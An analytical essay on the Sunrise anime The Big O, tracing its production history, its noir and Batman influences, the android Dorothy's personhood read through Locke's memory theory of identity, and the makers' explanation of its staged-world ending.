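# The Big O: memory, an android's personhood and a staged world in the Sunrise anime series

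## What is The Big O, and where did its city without memory come from?

*The Big O* is a 26-episode Japanese animated television series from the studio Sunrise, directed by Kazuyoshi Katayama with Chiaki J. Konaka as head writer. The first thirteen episodes ran on the satellite channel WOWOW from October 1999 to January 2000, and the other thirteen followed between January and March 2003. The series belongs to the mecha genre, Japanese science fiction about giant robots and their pilots, but its hero is a grown man in a black suit who works as a negotiator, and for long stretches it looks and sounds like an American detective film of the 1940s. The makers call the episodes "Acts" and number them from 1 to 26 across both seasons.

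### Paradigm City

Forty years before the story opens, something took away everyone's memory of the past. People in Paradigm City call it the Event, and nobody knows what it was. The hero, Roger Smith, describes the aftermath in the monologue that begins Act 1, which Chiba (2017) transcribes in *Forgetting Traumatic War Memory*. Roger says that people worked out how to run the machines and get electricity, and so managed "something like a civilization even without a history". He says only the old regret what they lost, but adds that memories are like nightmares and come when nobody expects them.

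In the series, "Memories" can mean visions or scraps of knowledge in someone's head, but also documents or machines left over from before the Event. Characters trade in them and kill for them. Roger looks about twenty-five, so he should be too young to have lost anything forty years ago, a discrepancy that the later Acts treat as important.

The city stands on a seacoast with a desert behind it. The well-off live in some comfort under large domes that cover part of the city, while everyone else lives in tenements outside. The Paradigm Corporation runs the city as a private police state. Its chairman regards only the people under the domes as true citizens and is pleased when a disaster gets rid of some of the others. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Big O* entry, the inhabitants believe they live in the last refuge of humanity. That belief is hard to reconcile with the arrival of foreign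 agents from a group called the Union, who come looking for Memories and revenge.

Chiba describes the Event as an unspecified war. Roger's visions of the city in flames, with giant robots marching through it, give this some support. But the visions are fragments, and the series never confirms what they show, so calling the Event a war is an interpretation.

Roger, a former Military Police officer, is the city's leading Negotiator. He is rich, vain and fond of house rules, and he secretly pilots Big O, one of the giant robots, or Megadeuses, that survive from before the Event. R. Dorothy Wayneright, an android in the form of a young woman, lives in his house, works off a debt to him and calls him a louse. Norman Burg, the one-eyed butler, cooks well and maintains Big O. Dan Dastun, Roger's former commander, heads the Military Police and resents needing a giant robot's help to do his job.

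Angel goes by several false names and collects Memories for employers outside the city. Jason Beck is a flashy crook whom Roger humiliates in the first case and who seeks revenge for much of the series. Schwarzwald was once Michael Seebach, a newspaper reporter. Chiba (2017), in *The Erasure of Collective Memory about War in The Big O*, treats him as the city's advocate of the public's right to know. That reading is fair but incomplete, because by the time he pilots his own Megadeus, Big Duo, his search for the truth has become a mania. Gordon Rosewater, the city's founder, has retired to grow tomatoes under a private dome and sees no use in digging up the past. His son Alex is the chairman and wants to revive the Megadeus Big Fau and make himself the city's god.

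### How an early episode goes

An early Act generally starts with a client. Roger takes the job, drives to a meeting in his armoured black sedan, and discovers that somebody has lied to him. He makes inquiries, often with Big Ear, an informant who sits in a bar reading the newspaper. The inquiries lead to something huge left over from before the Event, which eventually walks through the streets. The Military Police shoot at it without much effect. Roger calls Big O through his wristwatch, and an underground train delivers the robot beneath where he is standing. He declares that it is "showtime", and the fight destroys much of the neighbourhood.

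In the opening two-part story, a scientist hires Roger to recover his kidnapped daughter from Beck. The daughter turns out to be an android, the client dies, and Roger has to fight a giant robot called Dorothy-1. The android, who has nowhere else to go, moves into Roger's house.

Act 4 shows how unsettling the formula could be. Searching for the missing reporter Seebach, Roger climbs down into an abandoned subway, where the walls look newer the deeper he goes. As Chiba recounts the scene, terror overcomes him on the stairs and he loses consciousness before he reaches the bottom, where a Megadeus is waiting. The episode still ends with a robot fight, but the frightening part is the staircase, where Roger is afraid he might find out what lies under his own city.

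Roger's job as a negotiator was partly a joke. The makers first meant him to be a private eye but decided that this was too ordinary. They also saw a practical advantage in making him a negotiator, because if they made the talks fail every time, the robot could always wreck the place.

### A robot in search of a story

The Big O began as a robot design, before the hero had a profession or the city had lost its memory. In *O Big O, Where Art Thou?*, the anime columnist Mike Toole traces the series to 1996 and the last stages of *Giant Robo*, a lavish and very slow production based on the work of the comics artist Mitsuteru Yokoyama. Keiichi Sato, a 31-year-old designer and animator, had drawn some key frames and guest robots for its sixth episode. The job wasn't what he had expected, and before leaving he showed some drawings of a new robot to Katayama, who was directing episodes there. Sato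 imagined a machine that smashed cities, a pilot dressed in black, and a setting something like Batman's Gotham. Katayama liked the idea and began adding sketches and story ideas.

Sato later admitted that the series began as "a gimmick for a toy". According to Toole, he was thinking of elaborate die-cast models at a price only adult collectors would pay. Big O's forearms contain huge pistons that slam forward when it punches, a feature Katayama thought would be fun to have on a toy. Usually a toy company has a product and wants a programme to sell it, but here two animators designed the product and hoped a toy company would want it. Bandai's hobby division didn't want it, and the project went ahead with Bandai Visual, the group's video company. Sunrise still hoped for toy sales and asked for more robots, which is at least partly why the city has several Megadeuses.

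Other work then delayed the two men, whose plot at this stage was fairly conventional. A meteorite strikes the Earth and destroys most of civilization, leaving only one city. Engineers build a giant robot from a superalloy recovered from the meteorite, and the hero pilots it against the city's authorities. The finished series kept the lone city, the hostile regime and the hero piloting a giant robot, but dropped the meteorite.

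Konaka joined in 1999, when the designs were complete, and brought the idea of "a town without memory". He also developed Dorothy's character from little more than a note that an android girl lived with Roger. He later explained in *The Big O Visual*, the official Japanese companion to the series, that the amnesia saved him from having to invent a history for the robots.

A story about giant robots is normally expected to explain who built them, why, and how the hero got his. The meteorite plot did this with a disaster, a miracle metal and a construction project. The city's amnesia neatly removes the need, because no character can give the explanation and the writers need not have one. Roger can find a war machine under his house and know no more about it than the viewer does. The amnesia also makes new plots easy to invent, because anything may be lying under the streets or at the bottom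 of the sea.

The amnesia became the central theme only in the second season. Cartoon Network, the American channel that helped pay for it, wanted the story to end satisfactorily, so Konaka developed the idea of the forgetful city. He had originally left the past blank to avoid having to write it, but now he had to explain the gap, or at least give it a purpose.

Konaka's modest account may be incomplete. He gave it after the series had finished, and convenience explains why he wanted the past out of the way better than it explains why he chose forgetting, since a fire in the archives would have worked nearly as well. Chiba, who interviewed him in Tokyo in 2009, calls memory Konaka's leitmotif and cites *Serial Experiments Lain*, his 1998 series about a teenage girl and her computer, as an earlier example. He probably had a practical problem and solved it with a subject that already interested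 him.

The practical origin counts against reading the city as a coded history of Japan, at least as far as its makers' intentions go. Chiba reads Paradigm City as a figure for Hiroshima, with the domes standing for the ruined Atomic Bomb Dome and the surrounding water for the city's rivers, and reads the amnesia as Japan's wish to forget its defeat. The SF Encyclopedia takes the city to be New York, and Chiba also sees Manhattan in the map, connecting it with the Manhattan Project. The resemblance is weak evidence for either Hiroshima or New York because it is loose enough to fit both. In the story itself, the domes simply keep the rich away from the poor. Japanese viewers may well have thought of the war when they watched a city whose people would not discuss its past, but the record of how Sato, Katayama and Konaka put the series together does little to settle what it could mean to those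 viewers.

Chiba also takes the series to be an adaptation of Hitoshi Ariga's manga of the same name. The manga appeared in July 1999, three months before the broadcast, but Sunrise had asked for it to accompany the programme, and Ariga wrote a new story around Sato's existing designs.

### What the makers borrowed

Sato and Katayama openly acknowledged their influences and wanted *The Big O* to be a tribute to the programmes they had grown up with. Toole's list of sources includes the fictional detective Sam Spade and the British series *The Prisoner* and *Thunderbirds*. Some of these supplied little more than a joke or a prop, while others shaped how *The Big O* works.

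Katayama filmed the city in the style of film noir, the American crime cinema of the 1940s, with long shadows, tilted frames, and low camera angles that make Roger seem to rise out of the ground. Roger's voice-over also comes from noir, and it gives the audience the view of a man who knows only part of what is going on. Amnesia is another old noir device, in which a man under suspicion wakes with no memory of the night in question and cannot prove his innocence even to himself. Konaka puts everyone in the town in that position.

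Roger's slicked-back hair, double-breasted suit, gadgets, capable butler and friend on the police force all come from *Batman: The Animated Series*, on which Sunrise had worked as a subcontractor. The SF Encyclopedia's suggested description, "Batman without the costume", fits him well. He also shares Batman's dislike of guns, though he attributes it to being a gentleman, while Batman's comes from a private grief. Modelling Roger on Batman gave the series an adult lead in a genre full of anguished teenage pilots. Sato wanted a hero whom younger viewers could look up to and older ones could recognise.

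The look and weight of the machines came from *Giant Robo*. The Megadeuses are slow-moving, riveted metal hulks with arms like stovepipes. Katayama and his colleagues also came away from *Giant Robo* frustrated and keen to do better, because it had taken seven years to make, cost a great deal and sold poorly.

The battles draw most on *tokusatsu*, the Japanese live-action tradition of monsters, costumed heroes and model cities. In *SciFi JAPAN TV #13*, Ballard introduces a video interview in which Katayama talks about monsters and anime with evident delight. One of his models was *Super Robot Red Baron*, a live-action robot series with so little money that its big fights always took place outside the city. Katayama wanted to make the programme it could have been with a proper budget, which is a large part of why Big O fights among buildings. Toshihiko Sahashi's battle music recalls Akira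 Ifukube's scores for the Godzilla films. In Act 7, a creature comes out of the sea and tears through Paradigm City, which Chiba compares to Godzilla's rampage in the 1954 film.

Toole reports that Konaka thought of Roger as similar to Josef K, the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who is arrested one morning and never learns the charge. Both search for answers that stay out of reach. This conflicts with the Batman side of Roger's character, since Batman usually finds out who did it. When a pilot starts a Megadeus, its screen displays the words "Cast in the name of God, ye not guilty". Roger is therefore declared not guilty of an unnamed charge each time he starts the machine, which is another echo of Kafka, though perhaps an accidental one.

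### Who wrote what

For the first season, Konaka and a team of writers he had assembled outlined 26 episodes, of which Sunrise at first made only thirteen, and he scripted some of those himself. He wrote every script for the second season, which began with Act 14, so a line about memory quoted from an earlier Act may be by another writer working within Konaka's outline. Toole finds the later episodes "noticeably more meditative and weird", and Konaka said in interviews at the time that he wanted to explore the characters more than their robots and surroundings.

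## Is Dorothy a person, and does memory decide it?

Konaka could claim more credit for R. Dorothy Wayneright than for most things in the series. He says the finished Dorothy looks nothing like the one early sketch of her, and Toole quotes him as saying that her "personality, style of speech, and everything about her" came from him. That somewhat overstates his role, because his colleagues scripted most of the first season after Act 4, including Acts 6 and 9, which contribute as much to her character as anything he wrote before the break.

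The "R." stands for "robot" and comes from Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), in which a human policeman who dislikes robots has to work with one named R. Daneel Olivaw. Daneel looks human, so the initial identifies him as a robot. He also has the face of the dead scientist who designed him, as Dorothy has the face of a dead woman, though this similarity may be a coincidence.

### Two fathers and a giant sister

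In Act 1 Miguel Soldano, a wealthy scientist, sends Roger to a ruined hangar to exchange a briefcase of money for his kidnapped daughter. Soldano has haggled over the ransom, which is strange for a father. The girl has chalk-white skin and an old-fashioned dress like a doll's, and during the exchange Roger realises that she is an android. He destroys the briefcase before the kidnappers can escape with the money.

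Dorothy then turns up at Roger's house, and Norman shows her in. Roger says Norman must be senile to take an android for a human being. In the English dub she replies, "you couldn't tell the difference at first, either," according to Wrong Every Time's *The Big O*, a blogger's Act-by-Act viewing notes from 2020 and 2021. She had indeed fooled Roger at the hangar.

The android Dorothy asks Roger for protection. Roger learns that Soldano never had a daughter, drives Dorothy to Soldano's factory on the edge of the city, and finds him dying in the control room. Soldano has built Dorothy-1, a giant robot that Dorothy regards as her sister, for people he never wanted to work for. He dies calling Dorothy "Nightingale", and she shows him no particular affection. Roger then pilots Big O against Dorothy-1 and drives a piston into its chest.

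Dorothy disappears after the fight. In Act 2 Roger follows Soldano's last word to a club, the Nightingale, where she sings on stage and pretends not to know him. While she sings, Roger retells the story of an emperor who loved a mechanical bird. In Hans Christian Andersen's version, the mechanical bird breaks down and the living one comes back to save the emperor. Timothy Wayneright, the old man sitting with Dorothy at the club, has no living daughter who could come back. He lost her, the original Dorothy, and used Memories he had recovered to get an android made in her likeness. Soldano seems to have built the android, but in Act 15 Roger and Dorothy find a laboratory in Wayneright's house where work on her may have begun, so it is not quite clear how much each of her two fathers did.

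Beck shoots Wayneright, stuns Dorothy and wires her into the giant Dorothy-1 through a socket hidden by her hairband, using her as a circuit to regulate its power. The giant walks again with the hole from the first fight still in its chest, and Roger is about to finish it off when he sees her inside. He climbs out of Big O and pulls her loose, shouting, as Wrong Every Time transcribes it, "You're Dorothy Wayneright! Just be who you are!" The giant is useless without her, and the police arrest Beck.

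Roger's shout is strange because Dorothy Wayneright was the daughter who died, so taken literally, he is telling the copy to be the original. He clearly means the opposite, that she should stop being a part in somebody's machine, but he has no other name for her. Afterwards he tells her that Soldano raised her, while Wayneright and his memories breathed life into her.

In these two Acts, Roger accepts Dorothy as a client before he is willing to admit that she is a person. Serial Wordsmith (2013), a blog that followed the series, points out that he tells himself he need not get involved again and then does so because he made her a promise. She moves in because she owes him a fee. Keeping a promise to her and charging her a fee both treat her as a person rather than an appliance.

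### How Roger's view gives way

Dorothy is under five feet tall and weighs about 130 kilograms. As Serial Wordsmith notes, she moves like anybody else but is as solid as a statue when somebody tries to move her. Giant magnets catch her in Acts 9 and 15. In Act 6, when Roger gets out a tool to pick a lock, she pushes the door flat. She eats with the household but admits in Act 11 that she cannot taste anything. Wrong Every Time rightly takes her weight as a sign that the makers of *The Big O* did not want the audience to forget she is a machine, as science fiction often lets them do with likeable androids.

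Her voice has the same effect, up to a point. She speaks in a near monotone, as a machine might, but most of what she says is rude. Movie Mistakes quotes her line "Your sense of fashion, Roger... really reeks." To be sarcastic about Roger, she has to know how highly he thinks of himself, and she finds his weak spot nearly every time.

Roger at first assumes that Dorothy only imitates human behaviour. The SF Encyclopedia says she "quickly" proves to be sentient, which is true for the viewer, but Roger takes longer to accept it. In Act 4 she follows him into the abandoned subway and revives him after he collapses. She tells him that even her father "could never understand how I think", and she seems rather proud of it. Then the Archetype, a derelict Megadeus, comes after her, and she is afraid for the first time. Roger calls out, "Remember, you don't need to feel fear." This could be a reminder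 that machines have no use for fear. Wrong Every Time interprets it as comfort, which makes sense only if Roger believes she is frightened.

In Act 8, Dorothy takes in a stray kitten, and Roger notices a change in her that she has not noticed herself. This is hard to explain under the imitation theory, because a machine faking affection for other people's benefit would presumably have some record of doing so.

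Her own testimony is less reliable. When Roger asks in Act 15 whether Wayneright's house makes her nostalgic, she replies that she is thankful to have no such emotions. Shortly afterwards, the laboratory startles her badly. By Act 22 she is deceiving people on purpose. Angel, whom she envies, comes in from the rain, leaves a message for Roger and goes. When Norman asks whether anyone has visited, Dorothy says no. He looks at the wet footprints on the floor, and she tells him that she can lie too. According to the summary in *Episode 22 Transcript*, on the fan site Paradigm City, Roger also tucks a flower into her hair that day to show his appreciation.

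Roger keeps denying it aloud. When Beck taunts him about his "robot lover", Roger replies that such a thing is physically impossible, and Dorothy tells him he is cruel.

Dorothy is a character in a story, and its writers plainly intend viewers to take her feelings as real. They repeatedly give her private reactions that serve no purpose as imitation. A determined sceptic could still say that her fear, attachment and lies are only behaviour, which a good enough imitation would include. No further scene could refute that, and the same doubt applies to Norman. The harder question in the series is what other people are entitled to do with Dorothy.

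### Three other androids

Roger takes Dorothy to meet R. Instro in Act 6 because he is sick of waking up to her piano playing. Instro plays in a bar that his maker, Amadeus, built and left to him, and he agrees to teach her a nocturne. Gieseng, Amadeus's former research partner, then persuades him that his real function is to operate Constanze, a giant sound machine that the Paradigm Corporation paid for. Wrong Every Time's notes quote Instro as saying, "My father built it. And I... am his instrument." Roger fails to talk him out of it, and Constanze nearly tears Big O apart. Instro falters when Dorothy plays the nocturne, and Roger destroys the machine. Instro loses his hands getting free of it, but he returns to teaching after repairs, and by Act 17 he is playing the organ in a church.

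Amadeus built the android for both lives, including the piano, so the android cannot choose between them by following his maker's intentions. He chooses the one he cares about, but needs another android to remind him which that is. His choice is therefore not an escape from his programming.

The killer in Act 13 wears a red coat and murders people who say they remember things from before they were born. She leaves the "not guilty" message from Big O's screen written in blood. When Roger sees her face, it is Dorothy's. She gives her name as R.D., for "Red Destiny", and speaks in a harsher, more mechanical voice. She nearly kills Roger before Big O rises through the floor with the real Dorothy aboard and crushes R.D. Viewers learn much later that Alex Rosewater had activated her. The two androids share a model, a face and probably a laboratory, but nobody who has met both would confuse them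 for long, so Dorothy must be more than her design.

R. Frederick O'Reilly, an android inspector, arrives in Act 19, when somebody is blowing up androids with time bombs. The corporation gives him the case and attaches him to Dastun, who resents it. The SF Encyclopedia compares the pair to Asimov's detectives. In Asimov, though, the human policeman comes to respect his partner, and Dastun has more reason to be suspicious, because O'Reilly records everything he hears for the executives. Dastun tells O'Reilly to go to hell, then explains that the remark was meant for the executives.

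Dorothy has survived one of the bombs and glimpsed the bomber, so the two policemen hold her while they look through her memory. The Act is titled "Eyewitness", but they search her memory like a recording instead of questioning her as a witness. The killer turns out to be an android too. O'Reilly sacrifices an arm to destroy him, removes his memory chip and considers the job done. Dastun realises that the corporation was using O'Reilly as a puppet. O'Reilly had also realised this, but carried on. He has Dorothy's intelligence and apparently some of her insight. Unlike Instro, who eventually refuses to be used by others, O'Reilly understands how he is being used and accepts it.

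### Big Fau takes her memory, and Big O gets her help

Several people and machines try to use Dorothy as a component. In Act 9, Beck fixes a control device to her forehead and orders her to crush Roger, but she short-circuits herself to stop. In Act 17, a metal dragon called the Leviathan demands that she become part of it. When she refuses, it tries to smash her.

Alex Rosewater's Megadeus, Big Fau, has no core memory. When he first pilots it in Act 21, it stops obeying him and fires on the city. In Act 23 his assistant Alan Gabriel takes Beck out of prison and tells him to build a substitute core memory or be executed. Beck sends scorpion-like machines to Roger's house to seize Dorothy. In Act 24 Roger finds her motionless on the ledge of a building, with her memory drive gone. Beck has built the drive into an hourglass-shaped device at the back of Big Fau's cockpit, and Big Fau now works.

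In the last Act, Roger is drowning at the bottom of the sea when Dorothy wakes up without the drive, dives in and brings him out. Beck, who has changed sides, tells her how to activate Big O's most powerful weapon, and she plugs herself into the cockpit to do it. According to the official guidebook, she serves as the key while keeping her normal functions. She sits behind Roger, awake, and helps him fight.

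The wiring is much the same as in Act 2, and the same expert understands it. That time, Beck stunned Dorothy first, and Roger rescued her from the giant's workings. Here she connects herself, for her own purpose, and nobody has to remove any part of her for the machine to run. Consent matters to a person in a way it cannot to a spare part, and the contrast between the two scenes shows what Alex did wrong more clearly than anything else in the series.

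It also leaves a puzzle, because Alex has Dorothy's memories but not Dorothy herself, and Roger's Dorothy still knows whom to save even though she has lost those memories.

### Locke's test

The best-known theory tying personal identity to memory comes from the English philosopher John Locke, in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke asked what makes somebody today the same person as somebody in the past. He thought it was consciousness, not the body or the soul, and that a person reaches back exactly as far as his or her consciousness of past thoughts and actions. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the result would be the prince, even if the neighbours took him for the cobbler.

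The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the standard objection to Locke's rule in 1785. In his example, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers only capturing the flag. By Locke's rule the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. Later followers of Locke answered that a chain of overlapping memories between the general and the boy is enough. Reid also argued that remembering an action is how a man knows he did it and cannot be what makes him the one who did it.

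Locke also asked what a person is. He defined a person as a thinking being with reason that "can consider itself as itself" at different times and places, and he did not require it to be human. Someone could be a person without being the same person as anybody in the past. Discussions of *The Big O* tend to confuse the question of whether someone is a person with the question of whether they are the same person as before. Neither Konaka nor Katayama presented the series as an essay on Locke, so applying his ideas to the characters is an outside interpretation.

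Reid's objection concerns gradual forgetting, and the usual repair to Locke's theory answers it with a chain of overlapping memories. Paradigm City lost all its memories at once, so no such chain crosses the Event. Taken strictly, Locke's theory then implies that every older inhabitant is the same human being as before but a new person. The case of Wise, the rich client in Act 9, makes this less absurd than it sounds. His wife was already pregnant at the time of the Event. He fell in love with her just afterwards and brought up a boy who was not his. The father had presumably forgotten as well. It would be hard to hold Wise or anyone else to the marriages and debts of a life that nobody could remember. Yet the citizens were obviously persons before the Event and still are.

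The one senator who did remember, Roscoe Fitzgerald, appears in Act 15, and Dorothy works out that he is an android. By Locke's rule, he is the only senator who is demonstrably the same person as before the Event. Roger doubts that robots can care about protecting their memories. Wrong Every Time quotes Roscoe's reply: "is that a fantasy robots shouldn't indulge in, Roger Smith?" Alan Gabriel then kills Roscoe for the disc that stores his memories.

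In Act 13, Roger accuses Gordon Rosewater of implanting old memories in a group of children. Four of them are R.D.'s victims, and Roger, who has visions of children marked with barcodes, suspects he was also one of the group. Gordon talks about his tomatoes, which are synthetic copies with only the memory of the original's flavour. He thinks they will eventually become real tomatoes if he keeps repeating the process.

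If Roger did carry a dead pilot's memories, Locke's rule would make him the pilot. It would also make every other child who received them the pilot, so several people would all be one man, which is hard to maintain when R.D. can kill them separately. Reid's view fits this case better, because a copied memory is good evidence that somebody piloted Big O but no evidence that Roger did. Gordon later denies that Roger was one of the children, but he also claims to have hired Roger long ago, so Roger's age and origins remain uncertain.

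Roger doesn't wait for the answer. In Act 14 he wanders through a sunlit version of the city in which his house is a bank, and he decides that he has only been acting a part somebody else prepared. He sees a Dorothy with human eyes there, but she isn't the one he knows. The Dorothy he knows ends the crisis. "As long as you keep on calling me that name, I'll be Roger Smith," he says in Wrong Every Time's transcription. In Act 2 he had called her by her name to bring her back. This is a poor theory of identity, since people can call an impostor by the wrong name for years, but it works rather well as a decision about how to live, and he returns to the fight.

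Nothing Dorothy says or does suggests that she remembers being Wayneright's daughter, so by Locke's rule she is a different person. If Wayneright had managed to copy his dead daughter's memories into her, the rule would support counting her as his daughter, though with the same problem about copies that arises for Roger. Dorothy is a person regardless of her resemblance to the daughter, because she reasons, has opinions about herself and can refuse, which is all that Locke's definition requires.

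Paradigm City's *Megadei and Memories*, a fan essay on the philosophy of the series, argues that Dorothy can judge people because she has memories, even incomplete ones. This is plausible for most of the story, since someone who remembered nothing from one minute to the next could hardly disapprove of Roger so consistently. But she rescues Roger without the drive, which counts against the argument unless the drive held only part of her memory. The writers never explain how she woke, so the scene cannot refute Locke, though it suggests that they thought of her as more than the contents of a disc.

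At the end of Act 9, Dorothy has just heard Wise's story, in which two people without memories meet and fall in love. She asks Roger whether the two of them would also fall in love if they met and neither had memories. He is still thinking about her question in Act 24, beside her switched-off body.

Schwarzwald remembers his years as the reporter Michael Seebach well, so for Locke he is still Seebach. But little of his old life remains, because he has given up his name and job and cut himself off from his wife and children to find out what happened forty years ago. In Act 17 Angel reports that his body has turned up in the desert, and his ghost later appears in Big Duo. Locke's account could accommodate the ghost, since he allowed that a person might continue without the old body.

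Otaku USA Magazine's *The Beauty of the Mysteries That Await* treats Roger as the winner of his argument with Schwarzwald. Schwarzwald is consumed by his insistence on one truth, while Roger is free because he can live without knowing who he was. Roger's rule, stated in Act 11, is that anyone who wants a happy life in the city should leave memories alone when they pop up.

The contrast between Roger and Schwarzwald is real, but it makes Roger look better than he should. He breaks his rule in Act 13, when he looks for the library in his visions, and again in Act 20, when he returns to Gordon because of nightmares. He also has a house, a butler and two people who will tell him his name, while Schwarzwald's employer censored his articles and then tried to have him killed, which is why his face is bandaged.

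## What does the ending reveal about the world?

Gordon Rosewater twice tells Roger that the past he is looking for is not there. In Act 13, Roger first confronts him about the children with implanted memories. Gordon lists the cataclysm, the rampaging robots and the power of God in human hands, then adds, "It's all lies." Otaku USA Magazine's *Answering The Big Questions* treats the line as foreshadowing the finale, where Gordon does much the same thing.

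Act 22 makes him hard to believe. A monster's electric shocks give Roger visions. According to Paradigm City's summary, these include hundreds of Big Os marching and a pilot with Roger's face receiving the same kind of shock. Roger then stamps on a pedal he has never used, and a new set of weapons comes up. He learns where the pedal is from the visions, which is odd if nothing in them ever happened.

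### The last three Acts

In Act 24, Angel comes across a stage set while making her way underground. It is the cabin where, as a child, she first heard about the scars on her back. Dastun walks into a cinema and sees his own memories on the screen. Old men whom nobody has mentioned before arrive in small groups at Norman's garage, go to their stations and start repairing Big O.

In Act 25, beams of light fall from the sky and wreck much of the city in what looks like an attack by the Union. The Union's leader, Vera Ronstadt, is on the cabin set with Gordon after saving him from the fire Alex started at his farm. She says that Gordon grew children artificially to get his memories back, and that R.D. killed the ones who began to remember as adults. She also says that the city threw out the Union's founders forty years ago as inferior to the other children. Angel tries to kill Vera, who lashes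 her with a whip until Roger arrives and stops it.

Gordon then contradicts almost everyone. He says that Roger and Angel were never among the children, while Alex, waiting in Big Fau, learns that he was. Gordon also says that nobody can remember what happened forty years ago, apart from an occasional glimpse, and that Vera's Union does not exist. A gigantic array of stage lights hangs above the city, where the attackers should be. Gordon tells Angel that her scars show she is a memory. He also recalls hiring Roger long ago to negotiate with "the director" about changing the roles of all "the actors" in the city. Vera sets off a charge that wakes a monster called Behemoth, which Big O and the falling girders of the lighting rig destroy in under twenty seconds.

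Otaku USA Magazine takes Gordon's denial to mean that the world before the Event never existed. He could also be making the weaker claim that something did happen but nobody can remember it. The makers' later explanation fits only the weaker claim, because it depends on a real disaster.

Roger and Alex fight for much of Act 26. Big O cannot get past Big Fau's defences, and Alex drags it to the coast to throw it into the sea with Roger unconscious inside. Dastun persuades some of his men to open fire. Big O goes into the water anyway, but its chains catch Big Fau and pull it down too. Alex breaks free and surfaces, while Roger sinks and sees versions of Paradigm City from periods he cannot place. After Dorothy rescues him, he badly damages Big Fau with the weapon she activates.

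Meanwhile Gordon takes Angel down in a lift and tells her she has the power to hold back or release the memories from before the Event. At the bottom she goes on alone. Gordon lets go of his book and disappears.

A new Megadeus appears before either pilot can finish the fight. It looks like a photographic negative of Big O, and Dorothy recognises it as Big Venus. Whatever it passes through ceases to exist. Alex, Big Fau, the streets and the sky all disappear, until Big O is standing on a blank white grid.

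Roger negotiates with Angel, whose surname turns out to be Rosewater. He tells her that memory alone doesn't make the people of Paradigm City who they are. He says he isn't sure of his own past but will never forget meeting her, and he asks her to let go of hers and "live as a human being". The scene changes to an isolated control room, where Angel is watching Roger, and her own earlier meetings with him, on a bank of monitors. A book called *Metropolis* lies on the control panel. Its cover has a drawing of angel's wings, and the author's name is Angel Rosewater.

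Big Venus and Big O merge and vanish, and the city comes back. Roger drives through it just as he did at the start of Act 1. According to the fan-edited site TV Tropes, the only difference is that Dorothy and Angel are both there, watching him drive by. He also seems not to be wearing the watch he uses to call Big O, though this is easy to miss.

### How the earlier Acts prepare for it

The most important clue is the book *Metropolis*, which Roger first finds in Act 13, unfinished and with a list of R.D.'s victims tucked inside. Wrong Every Time identifies its author at that point as Gordon. Gordon tells Roger to work out the rest for himself, and no character explains how the book later becomes Angel's. The book shares its title with Fritz Lang's 1927 film about a city where the rich live above the workers and an inventor builds a robot double of a young woman, so in Act 13 it could have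 seemed like another of the series' many borrowings.

Dastun's visit to the cinema also has a precedent. In Act 10 he keeps dreaming of a woman in an old film who is shot on a boardwalk on a snowy night. He tracks a bomber to a boardwalk, finds that she looks like the actress, and shoots her. He weeps because he has just acted out the scene. Keiichi Hasegawa wrote that Act for the first season and may only have wanted a sad ending for a policeman. It still fits the finale well, since Dastun's past turns out to be a film that he reenacts in the present.

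The second season suggests more openly that the world is staged. In Act 14, as Wrong Every Time's *The Big O Episode 14* (2021) describes, Roger stands under a stage spotlight before an audience of his own silhouettes. By Act 16, according to Wrong Every Time's notes, the disc that Alan Gabriel steals from the android senator holds "memories of Paradigm's future", which could exist if the city's events were scripted. Act 17 is called "Leviathan", like the book in which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that imagination and memory are one thing under two names. Wrong Every Time's *The Big O Episode 18* (2022) connects Hobbes's line with the suspicion that somebody has made the city up. In Act 20 Gordon tells Roger that they have a contract, presumably the commission to negotiate with the director, but Roger cannot remember signing it.

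Apart from the theatrical vocabulary and Dastun's film, nearly all of this comes from Act 13 or later, which fits with Konaka making the amnesia his main theme late. It gives no reason to think that anyone had decided by 1999 that Angel was the author.

### The makers' explanation

So many Japanese viewers wrote in asking what had happened that Sato, Katayama and Konaka answered them in the official companion. Their answers circulate in English as an unsigned summary that condenses the reasoning and quotes hardly any of it, so the summary's outline is more reliable than its wording.

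Katayama describes Paradigm City as a story that Angel has created. Only she and Roger stand above the story, though she has also written herself into it. The story allows civilization to continue in some form, and she has built in a safeguard that restarts the story if the characters ever discover who created it. She has fallen in love with Roger, one of her characters, and arranges the plot so that they meet whenever he has a particularly hard case or investigates one of the city's mysteries.

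This explains why Angel keeps crossing Roger's path, which otherwise looks like lazy plotting. She is the power company's representative who hires him in Act 3 and the secretary who hires him in Act 4. In Act 7 she has already taken the submersible he came to rent. She puts him on Schwarzwald's trail in Act 12 and is at the abandoned library when he gets there in Act 13. Mysterious women are expected to turn up often in detective stories, so these coincidences don't prove Katayama's explanation, but it does provide a motive for them.

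According to Katayama, the plan fails because Angel becomes jealous of Roger's attachment to Dorothy. The series itself offers less support for this. The best evidence is in Act 21, when Angel finds Alan Gabriel about to stab Dorothy and is unwilling to stop him. In the next Act, however, she tells Dorothy that she likes her, although she knows Dorothy doesn't like her back. Angel may say this out of guilt, or Konaka may simply have wanted her to have mixed feelings.

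The trouble ends when Gordon realises that Angel is the creator, and she prepares to end the story with Big Venus. Konaka says that this would return everything to its ruined state immediately after the cataclysm forty years earlier. Angel can either let the city start again or end the story and leave the ruins. Roger persuades her to let it restart. This makes his speech on the white grid a real negotiation, but a viewer could not know that from Act 26, because nobody in it mentions the ruins.

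Roger only half fulfils Gordon's commission, which was to get the creator to give people their memories back. The city returns, but its citizens still have amnesia. This is still a good result for a negotiator whose talks were meant to fail, because the city has already disappeared when he starts speaking, and his words bring it back.

The companion's entry on Big Venus helps explain Gordon's remark that Angel is a memory. It describes Angel as the creator of the "stage" called Paradigm City, who has recognised her own existence as a memory and awakened to return to where she was before. This most likely means that the Angel Roger knows is a version of herself that the author put into the story, and that the Angel at the monitors is the author. The back of Big Venus also resembles the mark on Angel's back. But the entry doesn't state this explicitly, and it could also mean that the author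 herself is only somebody's memory.

### Two versions of the last scene

The companion also includes Konaka's script for Act 26, which ends differently. In his version, Angel has clearly changed roles and is now Roger's assistant. They repeat a scene from Act 1 in which Roger negotiates for the release of the kidnapped Dorothy Wayneright, and the script implies that this Dorothy is human.

Katayama changed the scene to make it more ambiguous. In the broadcast version, Angel stands at the roadside and Dorothy watches Roger go by. The scene doesn't show whether Angel works for Roger, has ever met him, or remembers being the author. It also doesn't show what Dorothy is.

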